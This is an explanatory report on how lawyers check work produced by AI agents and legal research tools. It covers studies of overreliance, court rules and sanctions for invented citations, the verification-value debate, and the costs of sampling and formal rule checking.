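Some developers did check closely. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know how it worked. Others let the agent run freely when they only needed a demonstration. It is sensible to check less when less is at stake, as long as people judge the stakes correctly.

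The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Of the 17 developers, 12 worked for the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. The interviews show what these developers did, but not how many errors they missed as a result.

### Which remedies have been put to the test

Making evidence easier to reach saves time, and people may not check at all unless checking takes less effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with a total of 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task oneself. But lower effort is not enough on its own, since people in the third Magentic-UI study found errors faster without finding more of them.

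A *cognitive forcing function* is meant to make people think before they accept an answer. The system might withhold its answer until the person has given one, or ask the person why the answer could be wrong. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), such measures can reduce overreliance, but people often find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three such measures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

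Much of this research concerns people who receive a single recommendation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions also apply to agents that act on their own. The Magentic-UI and HANSEL researchers both propose combining their interfaces with forcing functions, but neither group has tried it.

Telling people what they missed may help too. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. Their checks became more relevant and they interpreted what the checks showed better, though they did not check more often. Since everyone received feedback, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

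An obvious failure may also make people more careful, perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

| Remedy | Test on work done by agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linked requirements and assumptions | 12 people | Errors found faster, but not more of them; more confidence in wrong answers |
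| Rebuilt live pages | 14 people | Faster checking; no clear change in accuracy |
| Graph of steps and data | 20 people | More errors found; false alarms not measured |
| Feedback on earlier reviews | 36 people | More defects fixed, possibly because of practice |
| Giving one's own answer first | None of these studies | Mixed results for single recommendations |

The law firm could try this last remedy on the lines of its record that need the lawyer's judgment, for example by asking her to enter the date of service before she sees the one the agent used. If she enters October 6 and then sees October 2 in the record, she has a conflict to resolve. If she sees the agent's date first, next to a brief with the same date, she may find it reasonable and move on.

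## What the duty to verify requires of lawyers

The law firm's lawyer is still responsible for what the firm filed, even if she overlooks an error in the verification record. Courts required lawyers to check their filings long before AI, and courts and bar associations have recently explained how this duty applies to work done with AI.

*Mata v. Avianca*, decided by a federal court in Manhattan in 2023, made the problem widely known. Lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief that cited six court opinions invented by ChatGPT. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that the judge sanctioned (penalized) the lawyers because they kept vouching for the opinions after the court questioned whether they existed, not for merely using ChatGPT. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026,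 *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a paper in a federal trial court certifies that "existing law" supports its arguments, or that she has a serious argument for changing the law. She also certifies that she made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Sincerely believing that a case exists is no defense if a reasonable lawyer would have looked it up.

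### What the rules say about AI

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) gives lawyers national guidance on generative AI. According to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), an analysis of the rules that apply in New York, the opinion requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing of the tool gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". A firm that has tested its agent on uploads could therefore check its handling of uploads lightly, but those tests would not justify trusting the agent's legal research.

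The Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to New York's court rules, effective June 1, 2026. Part 161 contains a policy for all the state's courts and a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Under the policy, lawyers may prepare papers with AI, and courts should not require them to disclose it because their duties are the same whether or not they use it.

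The model rule applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves. Anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. By signing, the person certifies that this review took place and that the paper contains nothing invented. The court may impose sanctions if either is untrue.

The wording that requires this review appears only in the model rule, although the court system's announcement, *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System Has…* (2026), could give the impression that every court now requires it. Where a judge has not adopted the model rule, a signature still certifies under an older rule that the paper contains no false statement of material fact and no frivolous argument. *AI and the Courts*, a New York State Bar Association (NYSBA) article, describes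 Part 161 as largely reflecting duties that lawyers already had.

The leading decision in England and Wales is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI. In one of the two cases the court decided together, a solicitor had relied on citations the client had gathered partly with AI tools. A lawyer who receives finished research from an AI agent is in much the same position.

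### Verifying, reviewing and certifying

*Verifying* means checking a particular claim against a source, for example by looking up a case to see whether it exists and supports the sentence that cites it. *Reviewing* means reading the whole document and judging whether it is sound. *Certifying* means signing the document and accepting responsibility for it.

A lawyer can do any one of these without the others. She might verify every citation in a brief but not notice that one of its arguments hurts her client. Or she might read the brief carefully but look nothing up, and so miss an invented case with a plausible name. She can also sign without doing either. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* describes documents that licensed lawyers signed and filed or served, but that did not reflect the lawyers' own analysis. A court can search for a case to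 see if it exists, but proving that a lawyer contributed no judgment is much harder.

A signature therefore shows who is responsible, but not whether the review worked. The experiments with agents' work showed that people can examine evidence and still miss the error. New York's model rule goes a little further because the signer also certifies a result, so a lawyer who spends all day on a review but misses one invented case has still certified something false.

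### A written policy that a partner ignored

A June 2026 sanctions order in *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, shows how little a lawyer's signature can mean. In a dispute over legal fees, both sides filed papers that cited nonexistent cases. On each side, a lead lawyer from out of state prepared the papers, and a local lawyer's signature also appeared on them.

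| Lawyer | What the lawyer did | Did the firm have an AI policy? | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city's lead lawyer | Used AI research software and verified nothing | Yes | $3,500 fine; two-year ban from the court |
| The plaintiff's lead lawyer | Drafted with AI and verified nothing | No | $2,500 fine; two-year ban; a course on AI |
| The plaintiff's local lawyer | Discussed drafts but did not check the citations | Yes | $1,000 fine; removal from the case |
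| The city's local lawyer | Let the lead lawyer add his signature to papers he had not seen | No | $1,000 fine; removal from the case |

The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify the software's output independently, and she had attended courses that covered AI. The judge found that she knew the software was not designed for Mississippi law and acted in bad faith by using it anyway. She argued that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were fake, but the judge gave her no credit for that.

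Williams uses the case to argue that a policy cannot make up for missing evidence, because this one required lawyers to verify without specifying how much verification the tool and task needed. But the order suggests a simpler explanation, since the lawyer checked nothing and looking up any of the four fake cases would have exposed the problem. More detailed instructions would probably not have helped. The firm needed a check she could not skip, such as filing software that stops when it cannot match a citation to a real case.

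A judge's warning did not solve the problem either. Two months after apologizing at the hearing, the plaintiff's lead lawyer cited nonexistent cases and statutes in two papers filed in another court.

### What the case count can show

The AI Hallucination Cases database, which the researcher Damien Charlotin maintains, contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by November 23, a pace that would reach about 200 by the end of December, although late additions could raise that. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

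Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, counted 239 cases in the database that involved lawyers in the United States when it sanctioned a lawyer in February 2026 over fabricated material in a brief.

Counts of AI-related court cases in Britain depend on what is included. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 cases in October by including suspected ones. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales…* (2026) reports that a search of published judgments found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting the Guardian, describes a senior crown prosecutor who cited an invented case and gave an explanation that two High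 Court judges called "unsatisfactory".

None of these counts is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Charlotin's database mainly covers decisions in which a court dealt with invented material, so it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. It is even less likely to reveal cases that lawyers should have cited but never found.

### Why reading a brief cannot reveal a missing case

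Williams distinguishes two kinds of error. An *error of commission* is a mistake in the output, such as an invented citation, a misquoted source or a wrong account of what a court decided. An *error of omission* is something missing from the output, such as an important fact or a controlling case (one the court must follow).

A reader can look up a false statement in a brief, but an omission leaves nothing to look up. A brief that cites twelve cases reads the same whether those are the only ones that matter or a thirteenth defeats its argument, so a reader cannot tell which is true by checking only the brief. Logs have the same problem when entries may be missing.

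A specialist might read the brief and remember the thirteenth case, but she would then be comparing the brief with her own knowledge. Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. In practice, a lawyer can use quicker methods, such as running a separate search, looking for later decisions that cite the twelve cases, or reading the opponent's brief. These will find some omissions, but they can't prove that nothing is missing.

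Measuring omissions is possible when there is a fixed set of things to find. In large lawsuits, lawyers use software to find the relevant documents in a collection, and they judge it partly by its *recall*:

*recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents*

Suppose the software searches 100,000 documents, finds 4,050 relevant ones and rejects 90,000. Lawyers then read 1,000 of the rejected documents, chosen at random, and find five that are relevant. This suggests that the software missed about 450, so its recall is about 90% (4,050 out of 4,500). Courts have accepted this kind of evidence for more than a decade. But no fixed collection contains every authority that might bear on a legal argument, and lawyers may disagree about which ones are relevant.

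The rules also treat omissions less directly than inventions. New York's model rule concerns fabricated material, so a brief can comply with it and still miss a controlling case. The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer to tell the court about directly adverse controlling authority that she knows of and the other side has not disclosed. If she never found the case, her duties of competence and diligence apply instead. Williams cites a New York judge who says that ignoring controlling state decisions is a major problem in AI-generated filings.

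### Five options when checking is expensive

When a lawyer can verify something independently, as she can with a citation, Williams says that she has to. When verification is costly, he gives her five options. If the law firm wanted its agent to research a difficult question for the appeal, they would work as follows:

1. **Decline the task.** The firm does not take on the research.
2. **Do it without the tool.** A lawyer does the research herself.
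3. **Divide the task.** The agent does only the parts where the firm knows how reliable it is and can check the result, such as collecting the full text of cases that a lawyer has chosen.
4. **Verify everything.** The agent does the research and a lawyer checks all of it, even if she has to do it again.
5. **Verify what she can.** The lawyer checks the citations and quotations, accepts the risk that the agent missed something, and signs.

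The lawyer may not rely on the tool without any verification or review, and some of these options could still leave her liable if something goes wrong.

The last option is probably closest to how lawyers worked before AI, because nobody could prove their research was complete then either. But where a judge has adopted New York's model rule, the risk a lawyer accepts cannot include invented cases, since she certifies that there are none. Dividing the task suits the firm's filing job. The agent can upload the brief and send the emails, while a lawyer chooses the date from which the deadline runs.

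### If the machine's check is correct

A lawyer still has to answer for a brief even if a verifier correctly reports that every case in it exists and every quotation is accurate. Restrepo and colleagues explain that an AI system has no legal agency, so the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its content whichever tool produced it.

Apart from the wording of the rules, there are good reasons for a lawyer to verify the work herself rather than rely only on a program. A court can fine or suspend her, and a client who suffers a loss can make a claim against her, so she has a reason to be careful. A program's check is also limited to the question it answers, so it can establish that a case exists without showing that it was wise to cite it.

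The best objection to the duty to verify is that responsibility improves the work only if the responsible person can do something about the errors. Williams argues that lawyers have duties but not the means to meet them, because nobody has measured how often AI tools fail at particular legal tasks. A lawyer may take the blame for a risk she had no way to estimate. The burden is heavier for people without a lawyer, who may have to sign the same certification. And if a verifier becomes more accurate than the lawyer, making her repeat its work may take extra time without catching more errors.

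This objection hardly excuses the lawyers in *Withers*, who could easily have looked up the cases. It is much stronger for omissions, but even there it affects what a person should be responsible for more than whether anyone should be responsible. A lawyer who cannot usefully repeat a machine's check can still be responsible for choosing the verifier, testing it and deciding what it has to check.

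Formal Opinion 512 leaves some room for this approach, since a lawyer may verify less after suitable testing. The judge in *Withers* was stricter, quoting an earlier decision in which the court called the Rule 11 obligation "absolute" and said lawyers cannot outsource it to technology. The companies that sell these tools might eventually share the liability. Restrepo and colleagues mention a New York case in which product-liability claims over an algorithm's design survived a motion to dismiss, but courts have no settled doctrine for legal research tools.

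### Filing, service and deadlines

Most of this guidance concerns text. Part 161's definition of AI includes agents, because it covers systems that make "decisions influencing real or virtual environments". But its requirements apply to *papers*, meaning documents, such as briefs, prepared for submission to a court. The model rule also covers papers served on another party. If the law firm's appeal were before a New York judge who had adopted the rule, the lawyer would have to review the brief, but the rule would not require her to check whether the upload worked, the emails arrived or the calendar was right.

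The general duties of competence, diligence and supervision cover those actions, so they would probably require her to confirm the results that the verification record lists for all three jobs.

Under Rule 11, a court judges a lawyer's inquiry as of when she signs, so she has to check the citations before filing. Only afterwards can she confirm that the other parties were served.

Proof of service combines the two problems. Under Rule 25 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, a party that serves a paper outside the court's filing system generally files a statement by "the person who made service", giving the date, the method and the recipients. If an agent drafts this statement and the lawyer signs it, she certifies the agent's report as her own statement. She may sign before learning that an email bounced, and then have to correct the statement. It is also unclear who counts as "the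 person who made service" when an agent sent the emails.

In *Withers*, the city's local lawyer had let the lead lawyer sign earlier filings for him without reading them himself, and he did not know she was filing the new ones. The court's filing system notified him automatically, and he admitted that he should have reviewed the papers then. A lawyer who gives an agent standing permission to file under her name would probably do no better by saying she did not know what it had filed. She would have to open the document when the automatic notice arrived to find out.

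The consequences can differ too. A court can sanction a lawyer for an invented case even if it harmed nobody, while a malpractice claim requires a breach of duty that caused damage. If the agent miscalculates one of the firm's own deadlines, the client might lose the appeal, but a wrong date for the opponents' reply may do no harm. Restrepo and colleagues describe a hypothetical law firm chatbot that misstates the time limit for bringing a claim, causing someone to miss it. They treat this as a problem of competence and supervision that could lead to a malpractice claim.

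*Mata*, *Ayinde*, *Withers* and the Fifth Circuit's decision all concerned material that people had submitted, not actions that an agent took on its own. Formal Opinion 512 addresses generative AI tools. Williams concentrates on chat-based tools and notes only briefly that agents may fail in ways those tools do not. Of these authorities, Part 161 comes closest to addressing agents directly, but only through its definition. Other courts and bar associations may have gone further, so a firm should check for guidance in its own jurisdiction before letting an agent file or serve anything.

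### Procedures in place of error rates

Williams criticizes legal institutions more broadly for requiring a procedure when they cannot find evidence about how well AI tools work. To decide how far to rely on a tool, a lawyer needs to know how often it fails at the task, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them. The New York documents that Williams examined offer written policies, small private trials, human review, specialists, local measurements and training.

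The New York State Bar Association's ethics guidance tells lawyers to vet tools for reliability, although the association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. Another report directs legal aid organizations to establish their own error rates, although they have little money or expertise to do so. When the state court system approves a tool for judges and staff, the approval means that the tool is technologically safe, not that it is suitable for a particular legal task.

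Published evidence on how often these tools fail is narrow. One study that Williams cites found that commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, but it covered only a few products, which have probably changed since. A 2026 study tested automatic citation checkers on briefs with planted errors. The checker that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. Checkers reliably found nonexistent cases but not misrepresentations of real ones. A lawyer can use these results to decide where to look, but not to predict how often her own tool will fail on her case.

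Williams is right that the evidence is missing, but the criticism of procedures goes too far in one respect. A lawyer can look up a citation and learn whether the case exists without knowing an error rate. She does need an error rate when she wants to skip a check or cannot look up the possible errors. Williams also studied what the documents require in one state, not what happened when lawyers followed them, so the analysis cannot show how many errors the procedures prevent.

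Evidence should be easier to collect for an agent's actions than for its legal writing. The firm knows which filings it requested, and the docket shows whether each one arrived. Suppose the agent files 300 documents and an independent check finds all of them on the docket. If each filing had an independent chance *p* of failing, the probability of 300 successes would be

*(1 − p)³⁰⁰*

This is about 5% when *p* is 1%, so the firm could be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. That would give the firm what Formal Opinion 512 calls a reasonable basis for checking uploads less closely. For deadlines, a lawyer would first have to work out the correct date in each case. Williams also warns that models change, so the firm would need to test the agent again after an update.

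## What verification costs in legal work

The time a lawyer spends checking an agent's work reduces the time the agent saves her. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that in legal practice, checking often uses up nearly all the time saved.

### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, builds the argument from these premises:

1. A generative model reproduces patterns in its training data without any grasp of whether they are true, so any statement it produces may be false.
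2. Nobody can see how the model reached its answer, so a lawyer cannot find the errors by following its reasoning.
3. Lawyers owe duties of honesty and must not mislead the court, so they have to check everything the model produces.
4. The tool is therefore worth only what is left after checking.
5. The more important the work, the more a mistake costs the client, and the more important it is to check.

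The fourth premise gives the formula

*net value = efficiency gain − verification cost*

The gain from using AI includes savings in time, salaries and the firm's other resources. The cost is checking the output by hand for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Yuvaraj concludes, in a passage quoted in Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, that "AI's net value will often be negligible in legal practice". In a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj offers a stronger hypothesis, that any increase in efficiency will bring a correspondingly greater cost of verification.

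*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a test of commercial legal research tools, had already concluded that lawyers must either check every citation by hand, losing much of the promised efficiency, or use the tools without knowing the risks. Yuvaraj adds the claim that the work of checking increases with the efficiency gained.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a reply in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no new data, and in particular no study that times lawyers at work. It also argues that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one from scratch.

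The complaint about data is fair, although the critique contains no measured times either. The comparison with junior lawyers is more useful. If a partner would spend three hours reviewing a junior's memo and eight reviewing an agent's, using the agent adds only five hours of review. The two reviews differ somewhat, though, because a junior lawyer rarely invents a case and can explain why she left one out. A reader who replied to the critique pointed out that confirming a case does not exist can take a long time, and that reviewers have to check what the AI left out as much as what it included.

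The second premise also matters less than it seems to, because a lawyer can read a case without knowing how a model found it.

### Does the cost have to rise with the gain?

Yuvaraj's hypothesis runs together the importance of a check and the time it takes. For a legal memo, the time is roughly

*verification time = n × t + s*

Here *n* is the number of statements to check, *t* is the average time per check, and *s* is the time spent searching for anything the agent missed. A faster agent increases the gain but doesn't change *n*, *t* or *s*. A case also takes the same time to read however much money the client has at stake.

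Higher stakes do affect how many checks are worth making. On cost alone, a check is worthwhile if

*p × d × L > c*

where *p* is the chance that the statement is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, *L* is the loss if nobody does, and *c* is the cost of the check. *Parthenon Law* (2026), which describes a system of legal agents, values a lawyer's time at $349 an hour, so a six-minute check costs about $35. Suppose that 1% of statements are wrong and a check catches 90% of the errors. If an error would cost $1,000, the check is worth only $9 and the lawyer would skip it. If an error would cost $10,000, the check is worth $90.

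She therefore checks more statements as the stakes rise. Once she is checking all of them, verification takes more effort only if she checks each one more thoroughly. She would also take more care over important work she did by hand, so some of the extra effort would be needed even without the agent.

A lawyer's duties require her to check the citations in a court filing, whatever this calculation shows. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking AI-drafted briefs because sanctions make skipping the check more expensive than doing it. That cannot be true of all lawyers, since both lead lawyers in *Withers* faced the same penalties and verified nothing.

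The hypothesis is most plausible where checking means redoing the work. Searching for missing authority comes close to that, because a harder question takes longer to research both the first time and the second.

### A ten-hour memo

Suppose a memo takes a lawyer 10 hours by hand. An agent drafts it in one hour and cites 40 authorities, such as cases and statutes. The lawyer needs six minutes to check each one and four hours to search for authority the agent missed. The last column shows the times if the agent links each citation to the relevant passage and this cuts each check to two minutes. All these times are hypothetical.

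| | By hand | Agent, ordinary citations | Agent, linked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and drafting | 10 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| Checking 40 authorities | Included | 4 h | 1 h 20 min |
| Searching for missed authority | Included | 4 h | 4 h |
| Total | 10 h | 9 h | 6 h 20 min |
| Time saved | | 1 h | 3 h 40 min |

With ordinary citations, the agent saves time only if each check takes less than seven and a half minutes. Above the Law gives an example in which checking 25 citations could take eight hours or more, which is about 19 minutes each. At that rate, checking 40 authorities would take nearly 13 hours, and the lawyer would save time by writing the memo herself. Much of the disagreement about the paradox is therefore about how long each check takes, which neither Yuvaraj nor the critics measured.

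Links make errors of commission faster to find, but they don't help find omissions, because a case the agent never found has no link. In the last column, the search for missed authority takes up three-quarters of the checking time. Even if the lawyer could check every citation instantly, that search would limit the saving to five hours, and an agent that drafted the memo instantly would save only one more hour.

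If the lawyer skipped the search, she would save five hours with ordinary citations, or 7 hours 40 minutes with links, but risk missing a case. Whether this is careless depends on whether the agent misses more cases than she does, since she might also miss one when researching by hand and would not usually research the question twice. As Williams points out, she has no basis for checking less unless she can test the agent.

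The estimate of two minutes per check may also be too low. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of how well AI models verify legal citations, warns that a reviewer may miss errors if she only confirms that a case exists or accepts the model's explanation of why it is relevant. If half of the 40 authorities need a ten-minute reading and the rest need two minutes, the total is four hours again and the links save no time. A tool that reliably separated the easy citations from the difficult ones would still help her decide where to spend her time.

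### Trials that timed the work

The closest measurement of checking time comes from a trial in which checking was the whole task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines requests made to the Superior Court of Los Angeles by companies that buy people's unpaid debts. If the person being sued does not respond, the company can ask for judgment by default. Court staff must first check that the papers meet more than a dozen requirements, which takes an average of four minutes per case.

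The researchers built an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not. It extracts quotations from the file, confirms that each one appears there, and then writes a recommendation that cites them. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant by random assignment. Students who had the assistant still made every decision themselves.

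Students with the assistant spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, a saving of 12.8 seconds, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. They saved the most time when they had to find a fact in files averaging 55 pages, such as the date of the last payment (34%) or the debtor's address (31%). Tracing the debt through its successive owners takes more reasoning, and the 18% saving there was not statistically significant.

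This is good evidence that links can save enough time to be worth providing, but it also suggests that the saving in the memo example is high. The example cuts each check from six minutes to two, a reduction of 67%, which is about twice the largest saving in the trial. With a reduction of 34%, each check would take about four minutes, and the lawyer would save about 2 hours 20 minutes on the memo instead of 3 hours 40 minutes.

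The students could also look for some kinds of omission, because the file was closed and the law fixed what it had to contain. A reviewer with a list of requirements can notice that no document shows who owned the debt. Students with the assistant rejected 94% of the requests that were inconsistent with the original complaint, compared with 61% for students without it. For requests with faulty addresses, they rejected 63% with the assistant and 68% without it. There were fewer than 20 defects of each kind, so the difference for addresses is a single case.

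The researchers were testing their own tool, and the participants were new to the work and had up to ten minutes per case, more than twice the time court staff usually spend. Some students also accepted wrong recommendations on points that students without the assistant got right, although they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

Worledge and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut their time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time. This fits the idea that a tool saves checking time by pointing to the evidence rather than describing it.

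Other trials timed whole assignments. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. AI World (2026) summarizes a later trial of two newer tools, in which productivity rose by 38% to 140% on five of six tasks. If quality stayed the same, a gain of 140% would mean finishing in about 42% of the time. Work done with the tool that retrieved legal sources contained about as many invented statements as work done without AI, while work done with the other tool, a reasoning model, contained more.

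Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a trial with about 100 students. Those who used AI to synthesize legal materials worked faster and produced work that was 50% to 70% better. But when students used AI to revise memos they had already written, some of the strongest memos got worse. A lawyer who lets an agent edit good work therefore has to check the changes.

These trials are independent of the companies that sell the tools, and their large gains contradict the view that AI rarely saves lawyers time. However, the students were not signing anything, and no client or judge would act on their mistakes, so they may have checked less than a lawyer would before filing. If so, the trials overstate the time a lawyer would save.

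### What companies' surveys report

Surveys reach practicing lawyers, but companies with something to sell run most of them. Their results tend to suit the company.

Companies that sell software report that AI saves time. 8am, which makes software for law firms, surveyed legal professionals about their own use of generative AI. Among users, 38% said they saved one to five hours a week, 23% said they saved more, and only 6% reported no benefit, according to LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). In Wolters Kluwer's *Legal AI adoption* (2026), 62% of respondents reported saving 6% to 20% of their working week, or about two and a half to eight hours of a 40-hour week.

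Two companies that sell legal services done by people have run surveys on the checking that AI work needs. Factor surveyed more than 200 leaders in law firms and company legal departments and found that 69.7% of AI outputs still need targeted edits or extensive rework, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Access at 83%, But Trust Issues Remain* (2026). Its rival Morae surveyed 850 senior legal professionals, and Global Legal Post's *Majority of legal professionals say AI verification costs outweigh AI benefits* reports that 67% believe the burden of checking outweighs the benefits. Morae's own summary (2026) makes the weaker claim that they "fear" this.

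Both sets of results could be true, because a lawyer may save four hours a week and still resent the time she spends checking. But both rely on people's impressions, and none of the figures separates the time spent checking from the time saved. Only 41% of Morae's respondents said they check every output, so some of the hours that lawyers report saving may come from work that nobody checked.

Bloomberg Law, which sells research tools to lawyers, surveyed more than 700 of them. Its report, *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), describes AI as "not an efficiency bombshell". A firm could get a clearer measure of the time checking takes by recording it separately from drafting on its timesheets.

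### Why sampling works for document review

In large lawsuits, lawyers have long checked random samples to avoid checking everything. In the earlier example, a sample of 1,000 rejected documents was enough to estimate the software's recall at about 90%. At a minute per document, reading that sample takes about 17 hours, while reading all 90,000 rejected documents would take 1,500 hours.

The estimate has a margin of error. With five relevant documents in a sample of 1,000, the true share among all the rejected documents could plausibly be from 0.16% to 1.16% (a 95% confidence interval). The software found 4,050 relevant documents and might have missed between 150 and 1,050, so its recall lies between about 79% and 97%. The lawyers can narrow this range by reading a larger sample.

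This works because the collection is closed, every rejected document is equally likely to be selected, and the parties can tolerate some missed documents. None of these conditions is true of a single brief.

If one of a brief's 40 citations is fake, a lawyer who checks ten at random has a 25% chance of finding it. She would have to check 38 to have a 95% chance, so she may as well check them all, particularly since a single invented case can lead to sanctions.

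She has no suitable collection to sample from when she checks for omissions. Suppose a database contains a million court decisions, one of which controls the case and is missing from the brief. If she reads 1,000 decisions at random, her chance of finding it is one in a thousand. A targeted search is far more likely to find it, but she can't use that search to estimate what it missed.

### Sampling an agent's repeated actions

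Checking an agent that performs the same action thousands of times is much more like document review. The firm can get a complete list of the actions from its own systems, and a lawyer can determine the right result for each one.

Suppose an agent enters 2,000 deadlines a year and a lawyer needs six minutes to work out each one independently. Checking them all would take 200 hours, while checking a random sample of 300 would take 30 hours. If she finds no errors in the sample, the firm can conclude that the agent probably gets fewer than 1% of its deadlines wrong.

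But a 1% error rate across 2,000 deadlines means 20 are wrong, and the sample does not show which ones. The firm can use sampling to judge whether the agent is reliable enough to keep using, but not to confirm a particular client's deadline. It should check every entry for its own filing deadlines, where one mistake might lose an appeal. It can sample actions that are easy to correct, such as reminders of internal meetings.

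Errors also tend to cluster in unusual cases, and a random sample may include few of them. If 20 of the 2,000 deadlines followed a bounced email, a sample of 300 would include about three of them. A better approach is to have software flag every case with two possible dates of service or a bounced email, have a lawyer check all of those, and sample the rest. Where a program can compare each action with the system of record, as it can compare uploads with the docket, sampling is unnecessary because the program can check everything with very little effort.

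### The machine's share of the bill

Checking work with a language model can be expensive compared with doing the work. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured several common methods on tasks such as mathematics and coding, though not on legal tasks. The methods included having a model criticize and revise its own answer, taking the majority view from several answers, and having several models debate. Adding one verifier to one output made the work take up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much.

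The cost of verification may still be small for a law firm. If an agent's draft costs $1, a verifier at the top of that range would bring the total to about $53. At $349 an hour, that equals about nine minutes of a lawyer's time, so the verifier is worth its cost if it saves her ten minutes. If the draft costs $20, the total would be more than $1,000, and the verifier would have to save her about three hours.

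*Parthenon Law* estimates that a typical legal matter takes a person 12.6 hours and its agents about ten minutes. A supervising lawyer still has to review what the agents produce.

The delay can matter more than the price. Waiting half an hour for a verifier to check a one-minute step is harmless on most days, but not shortly before a filing deadline.

Ro and colleagues found that some expensive verification methods were no more accurate than cheaper ones, and that excessive checking sometimes made answers worse. They therefore built a system that checks only selected steps, which they chose by introducing faults into one step at a time and measuring how much the final answer changed. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. The system raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% over running without checks, and its checks cost 26% less than those of another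 method for choosing what to verify.

The system also saves time by starting the next step while a check is still running, and undoing that step if the check fails. This works while an agent is drafting a brief, but not when the next step is emailing it to opposing counsel, because a sent email can't be undone.

### Writing the rules as a program

Checking work with ordinary code costs much less than checking it with a language model, and some legal rules can be turned into code. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model translates statutes and precedents into a formal language, and a small program then checks each step of a legal analysis against the translated rules.

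Their language extends Catala, a programming language for statutes, which expresses a general rule together with its exceptions. The reply deadline in the law firm's appeal could look like this:

*(a court order sets another date | the party has been served := date of service + 21 days)*

The part before the bar is the exception, the middle is the condition, and the end is the result. The program works as follows:

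- If one exception applies, it returns the date in the court's order.
- If two exceptions apply and each gives a date, it reports a conflict.
- If no exception applies and the condition is true, it returns the date of service plus 21 days.
- If no exception applies and the condition is false, it returns no date.

For the two lawyers who received the brief on October 6, the program would return October 27. If the bounced email means that the third lawyer was never served, the program would correctly return no date for them.

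Most of the work comes at the beginning. If a lawyer and a programmer spent 20 hours writing and testing the deadline rules, and the firm then used them for 2,000 deadlines, that would be 36 seconds of work per deadline. Formal rules can also expose mistakes in existing software. Heydari and Leowald describe how Catala helped uncover an error in the program that France used to calculate family benefits.

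The program guarantees only that its answer follows from the rules and facts as someone entered them. If someone entered October 2 as the date of service, it would prove that the deadline is October 23, even if service took place on another day. The translation of the law into code can also be wrong. In one experiment that Heydari and Leowald cite, 88.8% of the code a model wrote for French tax law was valid Catala, but that figure measures only whether the code followed the language's grammar, not whether it captured the law.

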